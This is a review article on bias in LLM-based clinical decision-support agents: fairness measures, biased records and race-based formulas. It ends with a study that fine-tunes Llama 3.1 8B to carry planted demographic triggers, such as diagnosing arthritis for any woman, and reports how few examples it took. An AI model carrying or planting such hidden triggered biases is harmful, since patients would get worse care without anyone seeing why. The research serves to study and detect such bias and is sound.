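# Bias in AI agents that advise on diagnosis and treatment, and whether controlled synthetic patients can correct it

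## What is a clinical decision-support agent, and when is a difference in its advice unfair?

A clinical decision-support agent is a computer program that gathers information about a patient and recommends a diagnosis, a test, a treatment or a level of urgency. Current agents run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict and produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Much of that text describes medicine as doctors have practised it, including the times they treated some patients worse than others for no medical reason. An agent can reproduce this unequal treatment in its advice, and researchers call this bias. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Tsinghua University, suggested that agents could learn from invented patients and that developers could choose the mix of those patients to keep the agents fair. To judge this idea, we need to know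 how an agent works and to have a definition of unfair advice that an auditor could apply.

### From language model to agent

Developers train an LLM in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they train the model to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Given "The patient has crushing chest pain that spreads to the left", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, perhaps "arm". Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(next token | earlier tokens) over the whole text. This objective measures only how well the model predicts the text, so a prejudiced remark in a case report counts as much as a sound one.

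Med-PaLM, an early medical model from Google, had 540 billion parameters. Li and colleagues report that its 780 billion tokens of training text came from webpages, Wikipedia articles, source code, social media conversations, news, books and medical textbooks. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* that other developers also use existing medical records.

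The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers or alternative answers that people have ranked. Developers use fine-tuning to get a text predictor to follow instructions, and some also use it to specialise a model in medicine. *Enabling Scalable Evaluation of Unfair Patterns in Medical LLMs* (Fayyaz, Poulain and Beheshti, 2024) gives Google's Med-Gemini and the Meditron model as examples of specialised systems. General models such as Claude and Llama also give medical advice, because their general training text included textbooks and medical articles.

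An LLM alone takes in text and produces text. The software around it makes it an agent. A memory stores earlier cases and the conversation so far. Retrieval searches a collection of documents, such as treatment guidelines, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, so the model can use material that was not in its training text. Tools are other programs the model can call, such as a dose calculator or a hospital's system for ordering tests. Dialogue lets the agent ask the patient questions. Most of an agent's learning can take place in these additions rather than in the LLM. Agent Hospital leaves the LLM unchanged, and a doctor agent improves only through two stores that it consults for each new patient: a case base of past successes and an experience base of rules drawn from its mistakes.

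*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's diagnostic agent, MAI-DxO. The agent starts with two or three sentences about a patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The agent can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order a specific test, or commit to a diagnosis, which it may do only once. A second program holds the full case file and releases a finding only on request. Within MAI-DxO, a single LLM plays all five members of a panel. One member keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding, while another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A devil's advocate looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis,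 a steward blocks expensive tests of little value, and a checker makes sure the orders are valid. The panel debates, agrees on a move, and commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold.

A patient's identity could affect any of these steps. An agent might ask one patient fewer questions than another, or reach its threshold sooner, and counting correct final diagnoses would not reveal either difference.

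Diagnostic agents now score very well on simulated cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that these scores do not establish how patients would fare in a hospital.

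Even a perfect simulation would not settle whether an agent is fair, because an average score can hide a gap between groups. If an agent is right for 85% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the population, but for only 65% of everyone else, it still scores 83% overall. A benchmark of this kind also presents each patient once, with one identity, so it cannot show what the agent would have advised if the same patient had been poorer or of the other sex.

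### Warranted and unwarranted differences

Patient groups are patients who share a characteristic such as sex, race, age, income or insurance status, and an agent should often advise different groups differently. For example, if a woman and a man, both aged 30, have the same sudden pain low in the abdomen, the agent should recommend a pregnancy test only for the woman. She may have an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. The difference in advice is warranted because sex changes the odds of the disease. The shift in odds is usually smaller. Li and colleagues give the example of shingles, which is more common in people over 50, so a doctor agent is right to give some weight to age when a patient has a blistering rash.

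Suppose two patients have the same headache, history and examination findings, but their notes describe one as having a high income and the other a low one. If the agent recommends a scan for the first and painkillers for the second, that is an unwarranted difference, which is a difference in recommended care between patient groups that medical need doesn't explain. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes a study by Omar and colleagues (2025) that gave nine LLMs identical emergency cases with different social descriptions. According to the summary, the models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients, without clinical justification.

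Fayyaz and colleagues note that treating people differently by race may be justified for skin cancer but not for kidney disease. They also consider a difference justified when it arises from the measuring instrument. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, perform less well on Black patients, so the same reading can call for a different response. An auditor therefore has to use medical evidence to judge which differences are warranted for each condition.

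Some differences in advice are hard to classify as fair or unfair. Income, for example, can stand in for damp housing or missed check-ups, which do affect health. If the record already contains those facts, income adds little, and advice that still changes with it is hard to justify. If the record lacks them, the agent may be using income as a rough substitute for medical need. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, explain why statistics alone cannot settle such cases. The strictest definition of fairness is causal and requires that similar people not receive different treatment because of a protected characteristic. Observational data cannot establish the cause of a difference without assumptions that nobody can verify, so auditors use measures that are easier to compute but further from the causal definition.

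Paulus and Kent also limit the cases in which fairness is at stake. When doctor and patient both want the most accurate estimate so that they can weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms, their interests coincide. If race then predicts something that the other variables miss, including it improves decisions for every group. Fairness becomes an issue, they argue, when a prediction at one end of the scale is always better for the patient, as with priority for an organ or an intensive-care bed. They call such predictions polar. Triage can be polar too, since a patient whom the agent ranks as urgent goes ahead of someone else. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft will next test its agent on triage in emergency waiting rooms.

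Outside polar decisions, Paulus and Kent use the term "bias" for faulty data or design that makes a model work worse for one group. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* argues more broadly that any gap in performance between groups calls for ethical scrutiny, even one that favours disadvantaged patients, although some gaps matter more than others. The disagreement is partly about words. If an agent misses a patient's cancer because its training data included too little about people like her, she has a complaint on either account. The term "unwarranted difference" covers both the care she doesn't get and the bed that goes to someone else.

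### Three ways to measure fairness

An audit, a test of whether an agent's recommendations or errors differ between patient groups, needs a number to compute. The simplest comes from counterfactual pairs. An auditor writes one patient case in two versions that differ in a single non-clinical detail, such as "high income" and "low income", and submits both to the agent. Fayyaz and colleagues give the condition for fairness formally:

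P(Ŷ | X = x, A set to a) = P(Ŷ | X = x, A set to a′)

Here Ŷ is the agent's recommendation, A is the characteristic the auditor changes, and X is everything else in the case. Changing only the characteristic should not change the probability of any recommendation. The formula uses probabilities because an LLM can answer the same question differently on different runs, so running a single pair of cases once proves little.

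This test is practical because the auditor only has to check whether the two answers agree, without knowing the right answer. But it misleads when the characteristic is relevant to the disease. For example, an agent that recommended pregnancy tests equally to men and women would pass. Fayyaz and colleagues deal with this by looking up each condition in the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue of medical terms, and discarding test cases in which they cannot confirm that the condition and the characteristic are independent.

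There is a second blind spot that no filtering removes. Suppose a disease tends to cause chest pain in men and nausea in women, and an agent recognises it only by chest pain. Switching "man" to "woman" in a case does not change the agent's answer, because the agent responds only to the symptom, yet it misses the disease in far more women than men.

To catch that, an auditor compares miss rates. The miss rate is the share of patients with the disease whom the agent fails to identify, and it equals one minus the sensitivity. Fairness in this sense requires

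P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

where Y = 1 means that the patient is ill and Ŷ = 0 that the agent raises no alarm. A stricter version, equalized odds, which *TRIAGE* adopts, also demands equal rates of false alarm among healthy patients. Both versions depend on knowing who was truly ill, which makes them only as good as the recorded diagnoses.

The miss rate is the share of ill patients the agent fails to flag. A doctor reading a positive result, however, wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill. When it is equal across groups, the agent has predictive parity. For a model that predicts falls on a geriatric ward, the setting of *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care*, parity means that a warning about a 70-year-old is right as often as a warning about a 90-year-old.

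### Why the measures conflict

In general, no agent can satisfy all of these measures, though each seems like something a fair agent should satisfy. For example, suppose an agent has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups, so it flags 90% of the ill and clears 90% of the healthy in each. The disease affects 20% of patients in Group A and 5% in Group B.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
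|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 50 |
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Ill and missed | 20 | 5 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 95 |
| All flagged | 260 | 140 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 69% | 32% |

The miss rate is 10% in both groups. Yet a positive result is right about 69% of the time in Group A and about 32% in Group B, where most of the people flagged are healthy. The cause is the supply of healthy people available to be flagged by mistake. With sensitivity s, specificity c and disease rate p, the share of positive results that are right is

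sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

and it falls as p falls, even though s and c stay put. Negative results suffer much less. About 2.7% of the patients cleared in Group A are in fact ill, and about 0.6% in Group B. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning* reports the same lopsided pattern: when only the disease rate differs, the reliability of a positive result moves a good deal and that of a negative result only modestly.

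A developer could make positive results in Group B more reliable by raising the threshold for a positive there, but the agent would then detect fewer of the ill patients. If its ability to tell ill from healthy stays the same (that is, if its diagnostic odds ratio stays at 81), bringing the reliability of Group B's positives up to 69% cuts sensitivity from 90% to about 48%, so the agent would miss 26 of the 50 ill patients instead of 5. Lowering the threshold in Group A until only 32% of positives are correct would flag about half of the healthy people in that group.

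Paulus and Kent work through a milder example with the same outcome. At 80% sensitivity and specificity, a positive result is right 50% of the time in a group with a 20% disease rate and about 63% of the time in a group with a 30% rate. Making results mean the same in both groups raises the false-alarm rate in the second group from 20% to about 39%. The conflict disappears only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the predictions are perfect. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes these conditions as unattainable in practice.

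Stability across counterfactual pairs has the same problem. Suppose a treatment is worth its side effects only when the chance of disease is above one half. A patient in Group A with a positive result has a 69% chance of disease and should be treated, while a patient in Group B with the same result has a 32% chance and should be tested again. An agent that gave this advice would score worse on a counterfactual audit, because its recommendations would differ between patients who differ only in their group. An agent that ignored group and recommended treatment for everyone with a positive result would pass, but about two thirds of the Group B patients it recommended treating would not have the disease.

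This reasoning assumes that the 20% and 5% figures are accurate. If doctors have missed the disease more often in Group B, the gap between the figures is partly an error in the records, and advice that relies on it is unwarranted even if the arithmetic is correct.

Choosing among the measures is therefore a value judgment, as Paulus and Kent conclude, and it depends on the harm a mistake would do. For a disease that kills quickly and has a safe treatment, equal miss rates seem most important. If a positive result leads to surgery, the reliability of that result matters more. Stability across pairs is a good measure for details such as income in the scan example, which should carry no medical information once the clinical facts are given. An audit that reports an agent as "fair" is of little use unless it names the measure.

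### The Agent Hospital proposal

Li and colleagues built a simulated hospital in which LLM-driven doctors treat synthetic patients, which are invented cases that a program can produce in any number. In their closing discussion, they acknowledged that AI doctors tend to inherit and amplify the biases in their training data, with discriminatory results. As future work, they proposed developing techniques to "control the distribution of generated AI patients" and so make AI-driven care fair and equitable. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that the mix is easy to control by gender, age, country and disease, but they did not list race, income or insurance status. They also did not say which kind of fairness they meant. The choice matters because whoever sets the mix of patients also sets how common each disease appears to be in each group.

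## How does bias get into medical texts and records?

The mix of patients in ordinary medical text is not set by design. It depends on who came to the hospital, whom the doctors tested and what they wrote down, and bias can enter at each of these points. This produces three kinds of fault. In a fault of presence, a group of patients is missing or scarce. In a fault of truth, the data are wrong, for instance because a sick woman is counted as healthy when nobody checked. In a fault of wording, the facts may be right, but the patient is described in language that is doubting, blaming or belittling. The distinction matters for any repair, because adding patients from a neglected group can make up for scarcity, but if their diagnoses are wrong, it only adds more wrong diagnoses.

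### Patients who are missing

Treatment guidelines rest largely on clinical trials, whose participants often differ from the people who will take the drug. In *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, Zaaijer and Groen (2025) used US census data to assess enrollment in 341 pivotal trials for drugs approved in the US from 2017 to 2023. They counted a trial as having enough Asian, Black, Hispanic or White participants if that group's share of the trial was not significantly below its share of the population. Only 20 trials, or 6%, had enough participants from all four groups. Among the trials for drugs approved in 2023, 23% had enough Black participants and 81% had enough Asian participants.

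Black people are underrepresented in trials partly because many trials recruit abroad. Trials run entirely in the United States averaged 17.7% Black participants, more than the 13.7% in the population. The shortfall looks worse in cancer research. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* reports that cancer drug trials enrolled Black patients at about a quarter of the rate implied by population estimates, Hispanic patients at half and women at 83%.

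Zaaijer and Groen give the example of a gene variant that slows the body's processing of some drugs. It occurs in 76.5% of people with African ancestry and 2.8% of people with European ancestry, so a trial with mostly White participants could miss its effect. Any dosing advice based on that trial would then not account for it.

Textbooks have a similar gap. Nagata, Ohde and Kottner (2026), in *Representation of different skin colors in German nursing textbooks*, sorted 475 images from ten textbooks by skin colour. About 93% showed light skin, the rest showed medium skin, and none showed dark skin. *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning* found that brown and black skin made up 10.5% of the skin images in four widely used medical textbooks. A model that learns only from text never sees these pictures, but the clinicians who studied them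 write the records. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that the dermatologists who label images for AI training are themselves less accurate on darker skin, so the lack of dark skin in teaching material leads to wrong labels in the data.

Researchers also reuse a small number of hospital datasets. One of the best known, MIMIC-III, comes from a single Boston hospital with mostly White patients, and data from the US Veterans Health Administration come mainly from older men, according to *A scoping review of applications of natural language processing*. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* reviewed 30 studies of LLMs that summarise clinical text. Nineteen used US data, 26 used English, and only four gave any demographic information about the patients. Of 390 studies of clinical AI more broadly in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, 84% did not report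 the ethnic make-up of their data and 31% did not report gender, so developers who reuse such data often can't tell who is missing from it.

### Illness that nobody tested for

A patient can be present in the data and still have the wrong diagnosis. Developers often define a disease by a laboratory result, because reading every chart by hand would cost too much, and they count patients without a result as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe what follows. Let y be 1 if the patient is ill and t be 1 if a doctor orders the test. If the test is accurate, the label in the dataset is

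ỹ = t × y

so an ill patient without a test gets the same label, 0, as a healthy one.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a serious infection. Doctors test 80 of the infected patients in the first group and 60 in the second. The dataset will therefore show 80 infections in the first group and 60 in the second, making the infection look a quarter less common in the second group when it is equally common in both. This is label bias, which means that recorded diagnoses or outcomes are wrong more often for one patient group than for another. Adding more patients from the second group would not remove the bias if doctors kept testing them at the same rate, because the new records would have the same error.

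To find out whether doctors really test unequally, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, examined emergency visits at teaching hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor. They paired Black patients with White patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and the same triage score, the urgency rating that a nurse usually assigns on arrival. These are the results from Boston:

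| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count, before pairing | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| Complete blood count, after pairing | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel, after pairing | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture, after pairing | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage), after pairing | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Most of the raw gap disappeared when the researchers compared similar patients, and for troponin the gap was in the opposite direction. The Ann Arbor results were similar. Because blood cultures are uncommon, a difference of one or two percentage points meant that Black patients received about 8% fewer of them. Doctors use these cultures to find bloodstream infections, so an infection may never enter the record if they don't test for it.

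The gap in children's imaging appears to be wider. In more than 13 million emergency visits at 44 US hospitals, Black children were 18% less likely than white children to have a scan, after adjustment for other factors, according to the American Medical Association's *Should we order a CT for the kid?* Neither this comparison nor the laboratory study shows which group received the right amount of testing. Some of the difference could come from needless scans of white children, which would still affect the data by turning up more minor findings in that group.

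Doctors should test a group less if it has a lower risk of a disease, so Chang, Sjoding and Wiens reserve the term "undertesting" for lower testing rates among patients at the same risk. Undertesting creates false labels only if some of the untested patients are ill. They prove that even then, a model can sometimes rank patients equally well in both groups. If the groups have the same mix of clinical features, and the same features imply the same risk, the model cannot tell the groups apart, so the missing diagnoses distort its estimates equally in both. The researchers think real groups are rarely so similar. Heart attacks, for example, can cause different symptoms in women and men. If only the mix of features differs, the model can still rank patients equally well in both groups, under some simplifying assumptions, as long as the undertested group has the lower overall risk.

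### Spending as a stand-in for need

An accurate label can also measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that patients with the highest costs would need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the algorithm's scores and the patients' health records to check this assumption directly.

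Their sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital. They asked whether the same score meant the same state of health in both groups. Formally, if R is the risk score and H is a measure of health, a fair score requires

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where E stands for the average. The condition failed. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same help. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

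Obermeyer and colleagues report that Black patients cost more per year on average than White patients, $8,442 compared with $7,540, but also had more active chronic conditions, 1.90 compared with 1.20. Dividing cost by conditions gives roughly $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Black patients also made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits, which fits their explanation that unequal access to care held spending down.

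The algorithm's error arose because its developers treated money spent on care as the true measure of need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* recounts that such models predicted spending equally well for both racial groups, so an audit that checked predictions only against spending would have found nothing wrong. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* stresses that the error could occur even without race as an input.

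This fault could largely be repaired because researchers had a better measure available. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health. This cut the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. An untested infection can't be corrected for in this way, because the record contains nothing from which to recover it.

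### Race in the formulas

Some false values come from formulas that doctors adopted deliberately. Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, better kidney function than their creatinine levels indicated.

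The effect is easiest to see near a cut-off. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A White patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level did not, because the race adjustment multiplied the estimate by 1.159, raising it to about 21. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula, refitted without race.

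The change reduces accuracy. Compared with direct measurements, the new creatinine formula tends to slightly underestimate kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others, so Paulus and Kent's argument that race can improve a prediction has some merit here. But doctors also use the estimate to decide who gets a scarce organ, which makes it polar in their sense. An average difference between groups is a poor reason to delay an individual patient's place in the queue, particularly when "Black" covers people of very different ancestry. Where precision matters, doctors can measure a second blood marker, cystatin C, which reduces the error without using race.

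Lung tests raised the same issue because older reference values assumed that healthy Black people had smaller lung capacity. A reading that counted as impaired in a White patient could therefore count as normal in a Black one. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel decided against using race and ethnicity to interpret the results, to address the underdiagnosis of lung disease in Black patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that race terms in obstetric risk calculators also put Black patients at a disadvantage.

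All of these are factual errors, and they stay in medical records after the formulas are dropped. A record from 2015 still contains the old estimate and the diagnosis that a doctor based on it, and it may lack a referral that a correct estimate would have prompted. Faulty instruments also introduce errors, because a wrong reading can look normal in the record. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, pulse oximeters miss dangerously low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

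### Urgency scores

A triage score is a quick judgment, usually by a nurse, but datasets record it as if it were a measurement. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) analyses 339,400 emergency visits at one US children's hospital between 2019 and 2024. After adjustment for the main complaint, insurance, deprivation and other illnesses, Black children had 0.70 times the odds of White children of getting an "emergent" score and 0.77 times the odds of admission. Hispanic children had 0.80 times the odds of White children of being admitted.

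Doctors admitted Black children less often than White children with the same score. If nurses had simply required Black children to be sicker to get that score, doctors should have admitted them more often. Either doctors also required Black children to be sicker before admitting them, or the adjustment missed real differences in how ill the children were. Records alone can't settle this, because the people whose judgment is in question wrote them.

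There is firmer evidence that the scores are often wrong. According to a summary in MDedge, Sax and colleagues studied more than a million children's emergency visits in northern California and found that staff triaged only 34.1% of them correctly. Staff rated 58.5% as too urgent and 7.4% as not urgent enough, and how often they underrated children varied by sex, age, race and ethnicity. An agent that reproduced these scores perfectly would be wrong about two thirds of the time.

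Unequal triage also makes records inaccurate, which can hide other faults. If nurses underrate how sick one group is, comparing only patients with equal triage scores will understate unequal testing. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues checked for this by repeating their comparison without the triage score. The results were similar, so biased triage probably doesn't explain their findings.

### The wording of the record

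Stigmatizing language is wording that doubts, blames or belittles a patient. It can prejudice the reader of a medical note even when every fact in the note is correct. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) contrasts a patient who "refused to cooperate again" with one who "declined the procedure" after a discussion of its risks. Both patients said no, but only the first sounds difficult.

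Researchers have counted such wording in very large collections of notes, though they did not all count the same thing. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched for terms that guidelines on diabetes, addiction and pain advise against. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, chose 15 descriptors and trained a program to use context to tell a noncompliant patient from a "non-compliant balloon", a surgical device. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, looked for signs of disbelief, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian". Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, searched the notes of New York's public hospitals for nine terms, including "belligerent"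 and "difficult patient".

| Study | Notes | How common | Black patients compared with White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelstein and colleagues | 48,651 | 2.5% of notes | 0.67 percentage points more notes |
| Sun and colleagues | 40,113 | 8.2% of patients | 2.54 times the odds |
| Beach and colleagues | 13.1 million | 0.82% of notes | 1.29 times the odds |
| Gogia and colleagues | 15.0 million | 0.6% of notes | 4.1% of Black and 4.7% of White patients |

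How often stigmatizing language appears in medical records depends heavily on how it is defined. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites another large study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. Counts based on lists of explicit terms are a lower bound, since they miss subtler signals such as quotation marks used to cast doubt on a patient's words.

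Three of the four studies in the table found more of this language about Black patients. The New York study did not, perhaps partly because its word list leaves out "refused" and "noncompliant", which were among the most common descriptors in Sun and colleagues' Chicago notes. The language also varied with patients' circumstances. In New York, such terms appeared in the records of 15.9% of patients who had experienced homelessness and 15.3% of those with an alcohol or drug disorder, compared with 3.1% of patients overall. In Chicago, the odds of such language were 2.66 times as high for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, as for patients with private insurance, even after adjustment for race.

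Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain and, in the United States, mostly affects Black people. Studying it helps to separate the effects of race from those of circumstance. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) found that these patients had 2.46 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with Black patients who did not have the disease. Their odds were similar to those of patients with opioid use disorder. The researchers conclude that the bias may have more to do with opioid use than with race. If so, the bias against patients with sickle cell disease would still mostly harm Black people.

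Some of these words carry medical information. A doctor needs to know that a patient has not been taking insulin. But "noncompliant" also suggests a reason, and Sun and colleagues point out that the real reason is often cost or distrust of the health system. Disbelief is more serious because it can make the record inaccurate as well as badly worded. If a doctor writes that a patient "claims" to be in pain and therefore orders no test, the illness may go unrecorded. Sun and colleagues also describe an experiment by Goddu and colleagues in which clinicians who read a stigmatizing note about a hypothetical patient planned less aggressive pain treatment than those who read a neutral one.

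The same language is in the datasets that AI researchers share. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, identified 38,552 notes in MIMIC-III with stigmatizing terms about substance use, most often "etoh abuse", a shorthand for alcohol abuse. Copying spreads such terms further. Sun and colleagues cite a finding that clinicians typed only 18% of the text in hospital progress notes and imported most of the rest from earlier documents. Words that one doctor wrote in irritation at admission can therefore reappear in later notes, and each copy gives a model trained on those notes another example to learn from.

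## How do these biases reach an agent's decisions?

An LLM learns about patients only through text, so a bias in medical records or literature usually has to pass through training before it affects care. It can enter during pretraining, when the model learns which words go together, or during fine-tuning, when a small set of examples reshapes its answers. It can also enter after training, through the documents, stored cases and other agents that an agent consults.

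### Groups and diseases that appear together

If a disease often appears near the words "Black woman" in the pretraining text, the model will assign those words a higher probability the next time the disease comes up. But this is a different probability from the one a doctor needs. The doctor wants to know how likely the disease is, given the patient's group. Text mostly reflects how likely the group is, given the disease. Bayes' rule connects the two:

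P(group | disease) = P(disease | group) × P(group) / P(disease)

Suppose a disease affects 10% of a group that makes up 1% of the population, and 6% of a group that makes up 60%. Among 100,000 people, the small group has 100 patients and the large group has 3,600. Even representative text would mention patients from the large group 36 times as often, although members of the small group are at higher risk.

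*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) looked for such patterns in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text for training LLMs. It counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for racial, ethnic and gender groups. White people were the racial group mentioned most often for 87 of the diseases, and men were the gender mentioned most often for 59. Only 15 of the diseases had usable national survey data. Indigenous people often had the highest rate in those data, yet they were among the groups mentioned least in The Pile.

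The researchers then tested two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, whose developers had trained them on The Pile alone. They measured how probable each model found sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and used the results to rank the groups for each disease. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

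A τ of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The τ between the models' rankings and the real disease rates was close to zero. The models' rankings were usually closer to the counts from The Pile, especially for gender, but for race they matched even those counts poorly. For instance, Indigenous people came second to last in The Pile for 86 diseases, but the models put Hispanic people in that position for almost all of them.

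So word counts explain only part of what these models learned. The counts are also rough, because the researchers could not separate mentions of "white" patients from mentions of "white blood cells". The test sentence is about who the patients usually are, while the survey gives the rate in each group, so a model could get the sentence right and still have a low τ.

Fine-tuning on human preferences or further training on medical text did not fix the rankings. Chen and colleagues also tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, including versions trained in these ways, and none had a τ above 0.33 with real disease rates. Qwen1.5 models favoured Asian patients when the question was in English or Chinese, and Black patients when it was in Spanish or French. All of these models are now several generations old.

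*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) comes closer to treatment decisions than sentence-ranking tests do, because it measures how readily models prescribe opioids to different groups. The paper compares models trained on 89 billion tokens of health text with models trained on general web text. The models trained on health text overprescribed for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed for elderly ones. The web-trained models had different patterns, so using more medical text changed the bias without removing it.

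### Discarded claims that models repeat

Models also learn explicit statements about race, including ones that medicine has since rejected, because pretraining does not mark pages as out of date. For example, years of articles, lecture notes and calculators that use the kidney formula with the race multiplier remain available for models to learn from.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims and found some from all four models. One GPT-4 answer, for example, included the claim that normal lung function is 10–15% lower in Black people than in white people of the same age and size. All four models also described racial differences in skin thickness that don't exist.

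Race-based lung values appeared only when the question mentioned race, but the race-based kidney formula appeared even when it didn't, so deleting race from the question would not have eliminated the old formula. All the models correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback during fine-tuning may have corrected the most notorious falsehoods, which would leave the obscure ones in place. They could not check this because the companies had not disclosed how they trained the models.

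These chatbots are obsolete, and their mistakes are not evidence about current models. But the source of the mistakes remains. *How does my language model understand clinical text?* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) examined major collections of pretraining text and found that a non-negligible share of documents supported disputed medical claims, which models can then repeat.

### How few examples fine-tuning needs

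It is hard to trace a bias in a finished model back to particular pages among billions. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a bias themselves, so that they know exactly where it came from. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They planted three shortcuts, each in separate copies of the model:

- If the patient is a woman, diagnose rheumatoid arthritis.
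- If the patient is 19, 23 or 28 years old, choose aggressive treatment.
- If the patient is Asian, choose a low dose or a mild drug.

For each shortcut, another LLM wrote 2,000 multiple-choice cases. In 1,500 of them, the patient had the trigger characteristic and the training answer was the biased one. In the other 500, the patient belonged to a different group and the training answer was the original, clinically correct one. The contrast between the two sets helped the model learn to apply the bias only to the intended group. Records of unequal care contain a similar but much messier contrast.

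The researchers compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning makes the desired answer more probable. Direct preference optimization shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer and widens the gap between their probabilities. A trained model counted as a success if it gave the biased answer to the trigger group at least 75% of the time for the arthritis shortcut, or 60% for the others, without giving it too often to everyone else. The table shows average results for direct preference optimization on 50 test questions for each group.

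| Shortcut | Biased answers for the trigger group, before and after | Biased answers for other patients, before and after | Successful training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman: rheumatoid arthritis | 4% → 86% | 2% → 2% | 12 of 18 |
| Young: aggressive treatment | 30% → 63% | 23% → 34% | 8 of 36 |
| Asian: low dose or mild drug | 26% → 65% | 24% → 26% | 14 of 18 |

The models learned the arthritis shortcut almost perfectly. The age shortcut was harder to train in because the models tended to apply it to older patients too. Of the 603 models produced across all methods and settings, including those the researchers had blended back towards the original model, 163 met the standard.

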